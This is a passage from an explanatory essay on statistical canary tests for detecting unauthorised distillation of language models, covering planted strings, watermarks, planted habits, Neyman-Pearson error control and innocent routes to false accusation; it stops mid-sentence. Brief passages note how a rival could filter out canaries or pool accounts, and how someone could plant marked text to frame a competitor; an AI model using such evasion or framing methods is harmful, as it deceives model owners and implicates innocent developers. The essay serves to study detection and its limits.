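# Can a canary test bound false accusations of unauthorised distillation? Neyman-Pearson error control in practice

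## Distillation, canaries and the cost of a false accusation

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability for far less than it would cost to develop from scratch, so some companies forbid outsiders to distil their models. A company that suspects a rival of doing so can plant recognisable content, known as a canary, in the answers its model gives, and later check the rival's model for traces of it. This check is a statistical test that may lead to a public accusation, and the subject here is how often it would implicate an innocent developer.

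### Learning from another model's text

With language models, the whole process can run on plain text. Someone sends the teacher a long list of prompts, saves the answers, and then continues the student's training on the pairs until it finds the teacher's answers probable. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict them one at a time, so the quantity to minimise is a sum over tokens. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write it as

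$$\mathcal{L}(S) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i,\, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

where $q_i$ is the i-th prompt, $r_i^{(t)}$ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer to it, and $P_S$ is the probability that the student gives to that token after seeing the prompt and the earlier tokens. Nothing in the formula requires the teacher's weights or its internal probabilities. An ordinary paid account is enough.

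The formula also has no term that separates useful tokens from useless ones, and canaries depend on this. A planted oddity counts towards the loss in the same way as a correct step in a proof, so training pulls the student towards both.

Companies routinely distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and gives the example of AI labs making smaller, cheaper versions of their large models for customers. Even *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning from three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and the FBI), acknowledges that distillation in itself is a legitimate research technique.

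Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher owner's terms of use or access rules, such as a ban on customers in certain countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Training works the same way with or without permission, and the resulting students could have identical weights. A test of the model can therefore show only what it learned from, not whether its developer had permission.

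### What a canary looks like

The word "canary" comes from research on privacy and memorisation. *ContextLeak* (2025), a study of how models leak private examples from their prompts, defines a canary as a sequence of tokens that someone deliberately inserts into a dataset and can later identify. Its canaries were random character strings, rare words, and false statements such as "The sun rises from the west".

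*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) gives an example closer to the present problem, the made-up claim that "quantum-resistant hashing uses the Weinberg transform". A developer could insert that claim, in parentheses, into a small share of its model's answers about cryptography, and months later ask a suspect model which transform quantum-resistant hashing uses. If the suspect model replies "Weinberg", it has probably learned from those answers or from other text that copied them. Phrases of this kind had a detection rate of 59.8%, the highest of the five kinds of canary tested.

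Honest customers also read the false claim, which is an obvious drawback. Ma and colleagues avoid this by planting something harmless. They had a teacher model solve school maths problems and asked a second, larger model to rewrite a tenth of the teacher's reasoning traces (the step-by-step working that precedes an answer). Each rewritten trace kept its logic and final answer but included the equation "x137 = 666" somewhere inconspicuous. They then trained three small student models on the traces and checked whether each would complete "x137 =" with 666.

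With five queries per run, the test detected two of the students in 98% and 100% of runs, and the third, Llama-3.2-3B, in 55%. Twenty queries raised the rate for Llama-3.2-3B to 99%. Models that had never seen the traces produced false alarms in 0 to 2% of runs. A 2022 method, which replaces words with chosen synonyms and then counts them, falsely flagged undistilled models in 76 to 80% of runs with five queries and in nearly every run with twenty.

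Ma and colleagues conclude that their canary gives "essentially no false alarms". This is a strong result compared with the older method, but each of those percentages comes from testing a single model on 100 fresh draws of prompts, and they tested only three innocent models. Even if the three were a random sample of all innocent models and none had ever raised an alarm, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that flags 63% of innocent models.

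The better reason to expect few false alarms is that nothing in particular would lead an innocent model to write 666 after "x137 =". Even this reason is a little weak, because 666 is a much more popular number than, say, 418. The risk of a false alarm therefore depends on the canary's wording. Ma and colleagues also tried "My teacher = Canada Goose", which few models would produce unprompted, and a question asking whether the model was distilled from watermarked outputs, with "Yes" as the planted answer. An innocent model that tends to agree with its prompts might well give that answer.

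The planted equation remained detectable after the experimenters filtered or paraphrased the traces before training. However, every student learned from one teacher's traces alone, whereas a real suspect's developer would mix in a lot of other data. Trace rewriting can also make traces worse as training material, which may deter a rival but provides no evidence that the rival has distilled the model. In the same experiments, this cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%.

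### Marks without a message

Planted strings and facts are one family of canaries. Another is keyed watermarks, which carry no message that a reader could spot. When several next tokens would do, the teacher picks those selected by a secret key slightly more often, and whoever holds the key can later check whether the suspect model does the same.

The remaining family is planted habits. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter teacher a hidden instruction to finish each answer with a question about the user's purpose. Students picked up the habit. When asked what 3 + 3 is, one student answered 6 and then asked what the user would be using this calculation for in their project.

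The main study covered 63 students, one for each combination of three model families, seven versions of the training data and three random seeds. The teacher obeyed its instruction in 90.9% of answers. Yang and colleagues then gave every student 561 new prompts without the hidden instruction, and had another AI model judge whether each answer contained the habit. The judge agreed well with three human raters on a sample of 200 items across two kinds of marker. The table gives the share of answers in which students asked a question back.

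| Student family | Trained on unmarked answers | About a fifth of answers marked | All answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.00% | 15.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo | 0.65% | 32.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen | 1.67% | 16.0% | 41.1% |

The fully marked students showed the habit at 88.9% (Gemma), 80.9% (OLMo) and 45.2% (Qwen) of the teacher's rate. Customers might not mind the habit much. Twenty people chatted with the unmarked teacher and four marked versions, and each marked version's average satisfaction score was within 0.2 points of the unmarked teacher's on a five-point scale, although the participants were lab members and invited guests.

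The left-hand column matters most for false accusations. Its figures look reassuring, but all the students began as base models, which predict text and have not been trained as chat assistants. Yang and colleagues chose base models because a chat model may already have assistant-like habits that resemble the mark. That choice is sensible for testing whether a habit passes from teacher to student, but it is less helpful for judging a commercial suspect, which will almost always be a chat model. Chat models ask follow-up questions without anyone planting the habit. The study reports a rate for only one innocent chat model, the teacher without its hidden instruction, which asked a follow-up question in 0.2% of answers. Other chat models may do so far more often.

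How a tester can use any of these marks depends on their access to the suspect model. With open access, the tester can read the model's token probabilities, either because the developer has published the weights or because the interface reports them. The tester can then see that "Weinberg" is suspiciously probable even if the model never writes it. With closed access, the tester sees only generated text, so they have to ask many times and count how often the mark appears. Trace rewriting and asking back both work with closed access.

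### Two ways to be wrong

The null hypothesis of a canary test is the statement the tester tries to reject, here some version of "this model did not learn from our marked outputs". Rejecting it when it is true is a type I error, which here means a false accusation. The opposite mistake, a missed case, is failing to flag a model that did learn from the marked outputs. The test's level, written alpha, is the limit the tester sets beforehand on the probability of a type I error. Its power is the probability of flagging a model that did learn from the marked outputs.

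Suppose, for illustration, that innocent models ask back in 2% of their answers. The tester gives the suspect model 200 prompts and flags it if ten or more answers show the habit. If the answers are independent, an innocent model has a 0.75% chance of being flagged, so the rule meets a 1% significance level.

Now suppose the suspect asks back 12 times. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here it is the chance that an innocent model asks back 12 times or more, about 0.0008. (It is not the chance that the suspect is innocent, which people often take it for.)

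The test's power depends on how often the suspect still shows the habit after training. If the suspect returned a question in 15.5% of its answers, as the Gemma students did with a fifth of their data marked, the test would flag it practically every time. If other training data had reduced that rate to 4%, the test would flag it only 28% of the time.

A missed case leaves the accuser roughly where it stood before the test, and it can still look for other evidence. A false accusation falls on a named company. In 2026, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation, and the NSA, CISA and FBI named those three along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported OpenAI's own accusation against Moonshot.

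So it makes sense to cap false accusations first and accept whatever power is left. The weak point in the example is the 2%, which isn't based on data. Yang and colleagues measured two rates for unmarked students built on the same small Qwen base model. In the main study, where an AI judge looked for the habit, the rate was 1.67%. In an earlier pilot with a different teacher, they counted answers that ended in a question mark, and the unmarked student produced 23 in 452, or 5.09%.

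Under the rule above, an innocent model with a 5% rate reaches ten with probability 55%, although the test was designed to keep the probability of a false accusation to at most 1%. The p-value for the suspect's 12 questions rises from 0.0008 to 0.30. Only the assumed behaviour of an innocent model has changed, while the prompts, the threshold and the suspect's answers are the same.

The accuser cannot look up that number for a rival's model. It depends on the data, chat training and other teacher models that went into the suspect, which the rival has good reason to keep private. Can the accuser state a limit on false accusations without knowing how the suspect was trained?

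## What the Neyman-Pearson framework guarantees

The accuser can state such a limit if they know how often an innocent model would reach each possible score. They don't need to know how distilled models score, although knowing this helps them choose a good test. Both points go back to the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they complained that statisticians had often picked their test scores by "happy intuition". They proposed fixing the rate of false alarms first, then finding the test with that rate that misses least often.

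Neyman and Pearson thought that a test could supply a "rule of behaviour" but could not settle a single case. Someone who follows the rule over many cases will reject true hypotheses no more often than, say, once in a hundred. A 1% level therefore limits how often the accuser's procedure flags innocent companies, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular flagged company is guilty. Neyman and Pearson compared choosing the rate to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control the two kinds of error, but that which is worse depends on matters such as the severity of the punishment.

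### The likelihood ratio and the 1933 lemma

Suppose a developer has 20 canary prompts. Each has ten possible answers, such as ten invented names for the same algorithm, and the developer's model always gave the same one. The developer gives each prompt to a suspect model once and counts the matching answers. We assume that an innocent model matches on each prompt with probability 0.1, independently of the other prompts. Choosing the planted answers at random can justify this assumption. We also assume that a distilled model matches with probability 0.3.

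Neyman and Pearson call a hypothesis simple if it fixes the probability of every possible result, and both of these do. Write $P_0(x)$ for the probability of a result $x$ if the model is innocent and $P_1(x)$ for its probability if the model is distilled. The likelihood ratio is the second divided by the first. For a result with $m$ matches and $20-m$ misses it is

$$\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} = \left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right)^{m}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.9}\right)^{20-m}$$

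so each match triples the ratio and each miss cuts it by about a fifth. Four matches are 1.5 times as probable from a distilled model as from an innocent one, and seven matches are 83 times as probable.

Suppose a test flags a model when the likelihood ratio is at least some constant $c$, and its false-alarm probability is $\alpha$. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$ or less has higher power.

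Lehmann and Romano (2022), in the standard textbook chapter *Uniformly Most Powerful Tests*, explain the lemma by comparison with a shopper on a fixed budget. A sensible shopper ranks the goods by value per dollar and buys down the ranking until the money runs out. In the test, the budget is $\alpha$ and the goods are the results that could trigger a flag. Each result's price is its probability under innocence and its value is its probability under distillation, so value per dollar is the likelihood ratio.

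The proof takes a few lines. Let $R$ be the set of results that the likelihood ratio test flags, and let $S$ be the set that some rival test flags, with $P_0(S) \le P_0(R) = \alpha$. Results that both tests flag contribute equally to both, so we can ignore them. Every result that only $R$ contains has $P_1 \ge cP_0$, and every result that only $S$ contains has $P_1 < cP_0$. Hence

$$P_1(R) - P_1(S) = P_1(R \setminus S) - P_1(S \setminus R) \ge c\,[P_0(R \setminus S) - P_0(S \setminus R)] = c\,[P_0(R) - P_0(S)] \ge 0$$

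where $R \setminus S$ means the results in $R$ but not in $S$. The left-hand side is the power of the likelihood ratio test minus the power of its rival, so the rival can't be ahead.

In the example, the ratio rises with every extra match, so the best test simply flags a model whose match count reaches some threshold.

| Flag at this many matches or more | Likelihood ratio at the threshold | False alarms | Power |
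|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 13.3% | 89% |
| 5 | 5.6 | 4.3% | 76% |
| 6 | 22 | 1.1% | 58% |
| 7 | 83 | 0.24% | 39% |
| 8 | 322 | 0.04% | 23% |

A tester who flagged any model that matched on the first two prompts would have a 1% false alarm rate and 9% power. Flagging at seven matches gives a lower false alarm rate and higher power.

A developer who wants at most 1% false alarms can't set the threshold at six matches, because the table shows a false-alarm rate of 1.13% for that threshold. Raising it to seven reduces power from 58% to 39%. In theory, the developer could flag every model with seven or more matches and use a lottery to flag each model with exactly six with probability 86%. That would bring false alarms to exactly 1% and power to 56%. But some accusations would then depend partly on chance, and Lehmann and Romano note that practitioners don't usually accept such tests. The usual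 solution is to adopt a level that the test can attain exactly, here 1.13%.

A 5% level seems to me no more or less reasonable than 1%, since Lehmann and Romano trace the popularity of both to the convenience of short printed tables. They add that the choice of level should also take into account the power the test would have at that level.

The last two columns of the table trace a curve that no test of these 20 answers can beat, however it scores them. Researchers who study the privacy of training data use the same curve. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) describes it as the lowest miss rate that any test can reach at each false-alarm rate. Adding canaries improves the curve. With 40 prompts and a threshold of ten matches, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.5% and power rises to 80%.

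### What the false-alarm limit depends on

The 4.3% false-alarm rate does not depend on the assumed 0.3 match probability for distilled models. Neyman and Pearson remark that false alarms are very easy to control, because their probability depends on the null hypothesis alone. The alternative matters only for finding the test that misses least. If distilled models actually match with probability 0.2, flagging at five matches still gives 4.3% false alarms, but power drops from 76% to 37%. A wrong guess about distilled models can therefore increase missed cases but not false alarms.

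A canary test can therefore use any score and still keep its level. Lehmann and Romano show that under a simple null, the p-value of any numerical score is valid, meaning that when the null is true, it is 1% or lower at most 1% of the time. The score could be a match count, a sum of token probabilities or an AI judge's verdict. A poor score makes the test less likely to detect distillation, but does not by itself produce more false accusations.

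The tester needs to know the whole distribution of the score, not just its average. Suppose the 20 prompts are ten questions, each worded two ways, and an innocent model always gives the same answer to both wordings. It still matches on each prompt with probability 0.1 and averages two matches, but its matches come in pairs, so it reaches the threshold of five in 7.0% of tests instead of 4.3%.

### When the null hypothesis covers many models

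The hypothesis "this model was not distilled from ours" covers every other way of training a model, with any data and any chat training, so it does not fix the probability of any result. Neyman and Pearson call such a hypothesis composite, meaning that it is a collection of simple hypotheses and the tester doesn't know which of them holds. Their own examples were narrower, typically a normal distribution with an unknown mean or spread.

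For a composite null, the level has to hold for every member. Lehmann and Romano define the size of a test as its highest false-alarm probability anywhere in the null, and a test has level $\alpha$ if its size is at most $\alpha$:

$$\sup_{\theta \in H} P_\theta(\text{flag}) \le \alpha$$

Here $\theta$ is one way an innocent model might behave, $H$ is the set of all such ways, and "sup" means the largest value over that set, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest one.

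Suppose some of the planted names are easy to guess, and one innocent model matches with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1. If the developer flags models at five matches, the false-alarm probability for this model is 17%, about four times the nominal 4.3%. To keep it below 5%, the developer must raise the threshold to seven matches, which reduces it to 2.2%. The higher threshold also reduces power against a distilled model that matches with probability 0.3, from 76% to 39%.

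Adding prompts makes this fault worse if the developer still assumes a match rate of 0.1. With 100 prompts, flagging a model at 16 or more matches gives a false alarm rate of 4.0% if its true match rate is 0.1, and 43% if it is 0.15. A larger test can detect smaller departures from the assumed rate, whatever their cause, so a developer who adds prompts to settle doubts may become more confident in a false accusation.

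Another option is to bound the average false accusation rate across innocent models. But a low average doesn't protect a developer whose model is unusual, which matters when the accusation names a company. If nine in ten innocent models matched each canary with probability 0.1 and the tenth with probability 0.15, flagging models with five or more matches would accuse 5.6% of them on average, but the tenth model's developer would face a 17% risk. Neyman and Pearson considered giving weights to the members of a composite null and rejected the idea, largely because they doubted that anyone could put it into practice.

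Neyman and Pearson preferred to look for a test whose false-alarm probability is the same for every member of the null hypothesis. The standard example is Student's t-test, which tests the mean of a bell curve whose spread is unknown. It divides the observed deviation by the sample's spread, so the unknown spread cancels. Testers draw canaries at random for the same reason, because they want a score that has the same distribution for every innocent model, however its developers trained it.

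Without such a device, the null can be too broad to test. If it includes an innocent model that matches at 0.3, as the distilled model does, the two produce the same distribution of answers. Any test that flags the innocent model at most 5% of the time will flag the distilled one no more often, so the developer could do as well by ignoring the answers and flagging each suspect at random with 5% probability.

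### Tests that are best against every alternative

The alternative is also composite, since nobody knows in advance whether a distilled model will match with probability 0.2, 0.3 or 0.6. The lemma gives the best test against one specified alternative, and different alternatives generally have different best tests. Sometimes one test is best against all of them. Neyman and Pearson described this case in 1933, and such a test is now called uniformly most powerful.

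The match count gives such a test when every canary has the same match probability. Take any innocent rate $p_0$ and any higher distilled rate $p_1$. The likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{m}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{20-m}$$

and it rises with $m$ whatever the two rates are. Every alternative therefore ranks the possible results in the same order, from no matches to 20. The threshold depends only on $p_0$ and the level, so the developer can leave $p_1$ unspecified and still have the most powerful test. Flagging at five has 37% power if the distilled model matches at 0.2 and over 99% if it matches at 0.5, and no test with the same false-alarm limit does better in either case.

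Lehmann and Romano prove a more general version, which also covers the null "the match probability is at most 0.1". The probability of a flag increases with the match probability, so an innocent model is most likely to be flagged when its match probability is exactly 0.1. A limit on false accusations at 0.1 therefore also holds for innocent models with lower match probabilities, and the developer doesn't need to know those probabilities.

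Lehmann and Romano (2022) write in a later chapter, *The Minimax Principle*, that uniformly most powerful tests exist "only rarely". If a distilled model memorises some canaries better than others, the most powerful test gives those canaries more weight, but the developer doesn't know which ones they are. The simple count still keeps its false-alarm limit, but it may no longer be the most powerful test.

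A rival who discovered the canaries might train its model to avoid the planted answers, and the model would then match them less often than chance. The best test for this flags models with too few matches, so no single test is best against both this rival and one whose model matches more often than chance. With 20 prompts, a test for too few matches would hardly work, because an innocent model has no matches 12% of the time.

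### When the null is only approximately right

A developer may believe that innocent models match at a rate of about 0.1 without being sure of the exact figure. *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (Huber, 1965) shows how to test such approximate hypotheses. It starts from a weakness of the likelihood ratio, which multiplies one factor per observation, so a single very large factor can outweigh all the rest.

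The developer could add one more canary to the example, a long invented phrase, and assume that an innocent model would produce it with probability one in a million and a distilled model with probability 0.3. A match on this canary multiplies the likelihood ratio by 300,000, so a suspect that missed all 20 of the other canaries would still have a ratio of about 2,000. The case against it would rest on one answer and one guess about how rare the phrase is. If the phrase is a natural thing to write, an innocent model could produce it, and the developer would falsely accuse the company that made the model.

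Huber replaced each exact hypothesis with a neighbourhood of distributions around it. In one version, the neighbourhood of $P_0$ contains every distribution of the form

$$Q = (1-\varepsilon)P_0 + \varepsilon G$$

where $G$ can be anything. An innocent model's answer follows the developer's assumption most of the time, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it comes from a source about which the developer knows nothing. Huber proved that the best test in the worst case still multiplies likelihood ratios, but first cuts off each factor at a fixed floor and ceiling. The size of $\varepsilon$ determines both.

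With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the ceiling for the invented phrase is about 30, because an innocent model might now produce the phrase with a probability of about 1%, and 0.3 divided by 0.01 is 30. With the same correction for the other canaries, the suspect's overall ratio falls from 2,000 to about 0.26, which is mild evidence of innocence.

For the original 20 prompts, the correction changes only the threshold. Each prompt has two outcomes, match or miss, so the score still rises with the match count after clipping the factors. Suppose the developer allows the match probability to be off by up to 0.05 in either direction for both innocent and distilled models. The innocent model most likely to be falsely accused then matches with probability 0.15, and the distilled model hardest to detect matches with probability 0.25. Keeping false alarms below 5% again requires seven matches, and the guaranteed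 power is only 21%.

If the allowance grows to 0.1, an innocent model and a distilled one could both match at 0.2, so no useful test remains. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, state the general condition that the neighbourhoods must not overlap.

Huber and Strassen (1973), in *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, extended Huber's result to a broad class of neighbourhoods. They showed that the best worst-case test for these is an ordinary Neyman-Pearson test between one representative pair of distributions. In the example, that pair is 0.15 against 0.25. Not every kind of neighbourhood has such a test. *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the example of neighbourhoods based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution is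 from another.

Huber also did not explain how to choose his test's thresholds to meet a given level. Saha and Ramdas solve this problem with a running score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average under any distribution in the null neighbourhood. The tester flags the suspect if the score ever reaches $1/\alpha$, which happens with probability at most $\alpha$ if the null is true. This limit holds even if departures from the assumed behaviour depend on earlier answers, as long as each answer's distribution, given the earlier ones, stays within $\varepsilon$ of the null.

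All these methods take $\varepsilon$ as given. An upper bound on the error is easier to defend than an exact match probability, but the accuser still has to derive it from something other than the suspect's answers. Seven matches could come from a distilled model or from an innocent one for which the canaries are easy to guess. A small $\varepsilon$ also doesn't protect a developer who unknowingly bought a dataset containing the marked answers. That developer's model could match as often as one trained directly on the teacher's outputs, and whether flagging it counts as a false alarm depends on how the accuser words the null hypothesis.

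## Choosing the hypothesis: what a positive result would show

A company that says "they distilled our model" could mean any of four things. Each claim includes the one before it and goes further:

1. The suspect model's behaviour depends on which canary the company drew. With a different draw, the model would behave differently.
2. This is because the model's training data held marked text.
3. The marked text was in the data because the model's developer collected the teacher's outputs.
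4. The developer did so knowingly and without permission.

Most newspaper readers will take the accusation to mean the last of these claims, but a canary test can reject only the hypothesis that the first is false.

Suppose the company picked its canary $C$ at random from a set of alternatives, and let $M$ be everything the tester observes about the suspect model. The null hypothesis is

$$P(M \mid C = c) = P(M \mid C = c') \quad \text{for all } c, c'$$

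The null hypothesis is that the choice of canary made no difference to how the suspect model was likely to answer. This is true of every model whose training did not depend on which canary was drawn, so the company can get a p-value by ranking the real canary against the unused ones.

The formula doesn't specify how the draw came to affect the suspect. The earlier test with 40 prompts flags 0.5% of models that match by luck alone and 80% of models that match with probability 0.3. If a developer who has never used the teacher scrapes enough marked answers from the web to raise its model's match rate to 0.3, the test will flag that model 80% of the time. Those flags are correct if the null hypothesis is that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the draw, but they are false accusations if the null hypothesis is that the developer didn't collect the teacher's outputs. Under the second hypothesis,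 this developer's risk of a false accusation is 80% instead of 0.5%.

### From dependence to training data

A service can output a canary even if nobody trained a model on it. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic alleges that Chinese labs diverted their customers' prompts to Claude through fraudulent accounts and passed off the replies as their own. A tester who queried such a service would find many of Claude's canaries. A chatbot that searches the web while answering could also repeat a canary from a page it has just retrieved.

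If the suspect's weights are public, the tester can exclude both explanations by running the model offline. With closed access, the company can stop planting the canary some time before the test. A service that forwards prompts will then stop showing it, whereas a model that learned it should still show it. (This check doesn't exclude web search, which the tester would have to switch off.)

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, consider authors and publishers who want to prove to a judge that a model trained on their work. The natural null hypothesis is that the text wasn't in the training data, but they point out that it is unclear whether this covers a training set that contains a near copy of it.

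Zhang and colleagues make the hypothesis precise by imagining that the developer collects the text with its other data, then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. Outsiders can't measure a test's false alarm rate directly, because they lack the data and money to retrain the model many times without the text. Drawing the text at random avoids the retraining, but only if deleting the text also removes every other effect of the draw on the training data.

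### Publishing a text changes other texts

Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list and could just as easily have drawn "Leo Osborne". In the UK, Leo and Osborne are about as common as Harry and Potter. A developer then trains a model after removing every excerpt from the books, perhaps using only permissively licensed text such as Wikipedia.

This model was not trained on the books, so the null hypothesis is true. Yet it will very likely assign a higher probability to a passage from them with the name "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because it was trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A test that compares the two names would wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the books.

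To measure the false alarm rate correctly, someone would have to replace every mention of Harry Potter on the web, adjust for the books' influence on baby names, and train a new model on the result, for each name on the list. Zhang and colleagues mention a lawsuit with the same weakness, in which writers suing OpenAI offered as evidence that ChatGPT could summarise their books. ChatGPT might have learned to do that from Wikipedia.

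A canary should therefore carry no information that anyone would want to repeat. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a random-looking string hidden in a news page's code, where a web crawler will copy it but a reader won't see it.

The "Weinberg transform" fails this requirement badly. A student or blogger might write about it, and even a cryptographer's post denying that it exists would teach future models to connect the name with quantum-resistant hashing. An equation such as "x137 = 666" is much safer, since few people would have reason to discuss it. A keyed watermark is safer still, because readers can't see it.

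An AI company has less freedom here than a news publisher, because it can't hide a string from the customer who receives the answer. If the string looks random, a rival's engineers can also filter it out without losing anything useful. A canary that reads like ordinary content is harder to filter but more likely to spread.

Even a canary too dull for anyone to quote can end up on the web when someone pastes a whole answer into a page. This matters less to a publisher, who objects that a model learned from its article, wherever the developer found a copy. But when a company alleges distillation, the accused developer may have innocently trained on the pasted copy, and the test can't distinguish that from training on answers taken directly from the company's model. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found a similar limit in ordinary tests of whether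 a model was trained on a given sample. Those tests often flagged unused samples that closely resembled a used one, and they describe how an accused company could use this to discredit an auditor in court.

### Marked text that the developer never asked for

The best-documented innocent route is the public web. In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI models' outputs to train its reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek addressed the subject in the supplement to its Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). It wrote that it had trained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added, and that it had not intentionally included OpenAI's synthetic data in the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training. However, it had noticed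 that "some web pages contain a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model might have learned indirectly.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek went further in its exchanges with the journal's referees, telling them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be 100% sure of this, but he thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's method could probably work without such examples.

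DeepSeek has an obvious interest in this account and has not published its training data. It trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and "a significant number" of answers could be almost any share of that. But the claim is plausible, because people post chatbot answers online and web crawls collect some of them. If OpenAI had been planting canaries in ChatGPT's answers at the time, a positive test of R1 would have been consistent with both DeepSeek's account and OpenAI's suspicion.

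The strength of the signal might help a little to tell deliberate distillation from a web crawl, since distillation should usually leave more marked text in the data. But nobody knows how strong a signal to expect from each route. The company could also plant canaries only in material that customers rarely post, such as long reasoning traces, but even these can spread publicly. Tom's Hardware reports that datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning, with no clear provenance, already circulate on Hugging Face's site for sharing models and data. A developer who downloads one of these probably knows that the text came from Claude, but one who downloads a large mixture that someone else compiled from many such datasets may not.

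Hired annotators can also bring in marked text. Developers pay people to write example answers, but a worker in a hurry may paste the question into a rival's chatbot and submit its reply, canaries included. Text from outside suppliers carries the same risk. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as stating that it obtains proprietary datasets from third-party providers under signed agreements.

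A model can inherit a canary from its base model. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times. If R1 had picked up a canary, a company that built a product on it could inherit the canary without adding any marked answers. A company that trained a different model on R1's answers could inherit it too, provided that R1 repeated the planted fact or habit. The new model would then depend on the draw even though its own training data contained no text from the original teacher.

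Finally, someone could plant marked text to frame a competitor. They could ask the teacher a few hundred thousand questions and post the answers on web pages or in a free dataset that the competitor is likely to use. They wouldn't need to know what the canaries were, because the answers would already contain them. A 1% level doesn't protect the competitor from this, since it limits only the flags that arise by chance in a model that had no contact with the draw.

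The accuser needs evidence of where the marked text in the data came from to show that the developer collected it. The accused could often provide this by identifying the file or supplier. But relying on the accused for this evidence puts the burden of proof on them, and they may have good commercial reasons to keep their data private.

### Knowledge and permission

Some developers collect a teacher's outputs but are not clearly guilty of anything. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, notes that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission.

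In some cases, a canary would add little. The Reuters reporters describe a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers published all this in a paper, so a positive canary test would only confirm what they had already disclosed. It would not help anyone decide whether a university project competes with OpenAI.

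Resold transcripts are harder to judge. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of proxies that sell access to Anthropic's models for as little as 10% of the official price to professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists, among others. Every prompt and answer passes through the proxy, which can keep copies, and several Chinese developers said that harvesting these logs was the actual business. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* cautions that ChinaTalk's report rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. However, ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a similar allegation from Anthropic, which lists buying user transcripts from resellers among the labs' methods.

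A lab that buys such logs very likely knows which model they came from. But it may never have agreed to that model's terms of use, and whether those terms bind it is a legal question. The students who typed the prompts may not have known that anyone would sell the logs.

The evidence for this last step is therefore mostly about people: contracts, emails, and attempts to avoid detection. In its February 2026 accusation, Anthropic cited over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Anthropic traced those accounts to the right companies, they are much better evidence of knowledge than a canary could be, because someone who opens thousands of fake accounts presumably knows that they lack permission. But account logs don't show what anyone did with the answers afterwards, which a canary test could help establish.

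### Canaries for particular accounts

A company could rule out some innocent explanations by planting canaries only in answers to accounts that it already suspects. Its other customers would then have no marked text to post online, so a positive result would mean that text from the suspected accounts reached the model somehow.

The company could also draw two canaries at random, one for the suspected accounts and one for everyone else. A developer who only crawls the web should mostly collect the second, because there are far more ordinary customers. If the suspect model clearly favours the first, its training data probably included a disproportionate number of answers given to the suspected accounts.

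What a positive result would show depends on how the company chose those accounts. If it suspects them partly because they seem to connect from China, the list will include ChinaTalk's students and hobbyists. Those people post on Chinese websites, which Chinese developers crawl. An innocent Chinese developer's model could then favour the suspected accounts' canary because of geography alone.

Giving every account its own canary sounds like a more precise tool, but a rival can defeat it by pooling accounts, perhaps without meaning to. Return to the 40 canary prompts, each with ten possible names for the same algorithm, and let the company draw a separate set of names for each account. Suppose the rival asks all 40 questions from $n$ accounts and trains on all the answers equally, and its model then gives each name as often as it appeared in training. The model will match one particular account's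 names with probability

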